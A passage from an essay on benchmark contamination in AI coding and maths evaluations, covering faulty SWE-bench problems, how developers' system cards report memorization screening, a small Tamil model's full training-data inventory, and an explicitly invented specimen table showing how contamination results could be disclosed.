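Exposure also helps a model more when the tests are faulty, because a model trained on the original fix may supply a detail that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Anthropic's auditor might miss this, since a model can recall one name from the release notes and write the rest of the code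 itself.

The count of faulty problems also gives a rough check on later scores. If nobody could solve the 82 problems without inside knowledge, a model with no exposure could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 problems in an average run and must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

This doesn't prove that it had memorized them. OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult *or* impossible, and a strong model may sometimes guess a hidden requirement from the surrounding code. But a score that high needs an explanation, and reporting the results for the 82 problems separately would help provide one.

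OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found much less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. It later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because their tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. A benchmark can therefore have little contamination and still measure ability poorly.

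### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI stopped, but with less information about exposure. In June 2026 it reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. For its memorization screening, it referred readers to the earlier Mythos Preview card, which describes the method but can't contain results for Mythos 5. In April, Anthropic had also written that SWE-bench Pro had "no public ground-truth leakage", although its own auditor had found signs of memorization on that benchmark. It corrected "no" to "reduced" in June.

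In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but didn't mention screening for contamination alongside the result. The model's system card has no section on the subject either. Readers therefore can't tell whether the small gains since April reflect better programming or more exposure.

For mathematics, Anthropic used questions newer than the training data. The July card gives Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026 and reports the model's results on that July's International Mathematical Olympiad and on 49 research problems from June. Both sets are small, and results on them don't measure how much exposure affected scores on older benchmarks.

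### A small model with a complete inventory

Small developers can sometimes report exposure more fully than large ones. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters. The whole project, including an earlier model, used about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services. The team kept an inventory of every document used in pretraining so it could search for overlap with tests.

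The team accounts for each stage of training separately: 43.5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, 6.5 billion in a final stage, and 222,662 records in fine-tuning. This makes it possible to tell at which stage a test question entered the data.

Kumaresan and colleagues also disclose exposure next to the scores it affects. In one test, the model picked the right software tool for all 25 prompts and filled in the details exactly for 16. The abstract discloses in the same sentence as these scores that the team had used the prompts to choose between versions of the model, and that the training data includes the tools' specifications. Readers can therefore see that the perfect score is little evidence of how well the model would pick unfamiliar tools.

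A native speaker wrote the 100 prompts for the main comparison of chat quality after the team had fixed the training data, and the team chose the final model before generating any replies. With a language model as judge, the new model had a net preference of 30 points over an earlier version (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 45.0). Exposure to the prompts therefore can't explain this result, although using a model to judge chat quality has weaknesses of its own.

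The inventory is easier to manage for Agaram because its 50 billion pretraining tokens are less than 1% of what Olmo 3 trained on. But a large developer has far more money to keep such records.

### A specimen report

The table shows what a developer could publish with a score. The model, the benchmark and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 390 of 500 correct (78.0%) |
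| Flagged questions | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Score on flagged questions | 52 of 60 (86.7%) |
| Score on unflagged questions | 338 of 440 (76.8%) |
| Matching rule | Any shared run of 13 words in the question or answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| Training stages searched | Pretraining and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning |
| Benchmarks not searched | The names of any others on which the developer reports scores |
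| Estimated effect | The model got 47 of the 60 flagged questions right after rewording, so exposure added about 1 point to the overall score |
| Practice on the task | 20,000 exercises in the same format, used in fine-tuning |
| Question list | IDs of the 60 flagged questions |

Removing the flagged questions lowers the score by only 1.2 points, partly because they make up 12% of the test. The model scored 9.8 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others. Because only 60 questions were flagged, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 0.4 to 19 points, so the true difference could be very small.

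None of these scores shows how many of the 52 correct answers the model owed to exposure. Without exposure, it would have scored 67.6% on the full test (338 out of 500) if it owed all 52 to exposure, and 78.0% if it owed none. The model lost five correct answers when the questions were reworded, which suggests that it would have scored 77.0% (385 out of 500) without exposure. This estimate could be too high, because a model may still recognize a reworded question.

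**The matching rule** matters because it can leave exposed questions unflagged. Suppose the corpus also contains reworded copies of 120 of the 440 unflagged questions, and the model answered 24 of those questions correctly only because of the copies. Without the copies, it would have scored 314 out of 440, or 71.4%. A reader who knows that the developer searched only for runs of 13 words can allow for this possibility.

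It also helps to know what kind of match the developer found. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that exact copies, paraphrases, solution templates, descriptions of the benchmark and repeated public discussion may affect performance differently. Suppose that 19 of the 60 flagged questions had leaked with their answers. If the model got all 19 right but only 33 of the other 41 (80%), the leaked answers would be the main concern.

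Listing **the training stages** shows where leaks could remain (in the example, the reinforcement learning data). Listing **the benchmarks not searched** matters because readers may otherwise assume that a missing overlap figure means no overlap.

Practice on the task may have helped the model on all 500 questions, so a list of flagged questions cannot account for it, and the developer has to disclose it separately.

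The question IDs are most useful for comparing models. Suppose a rival model's developer flags 20 of the 500 questions, none of them among the first developer's 60. If each developer publishes a score on its own unflagged questions, one score covers 440 questions and the other 480, and the extra questions may be easier. With both lists of IDs and the results for each question, a reader can compare the two models on the 420 questions that neither developer flagged.
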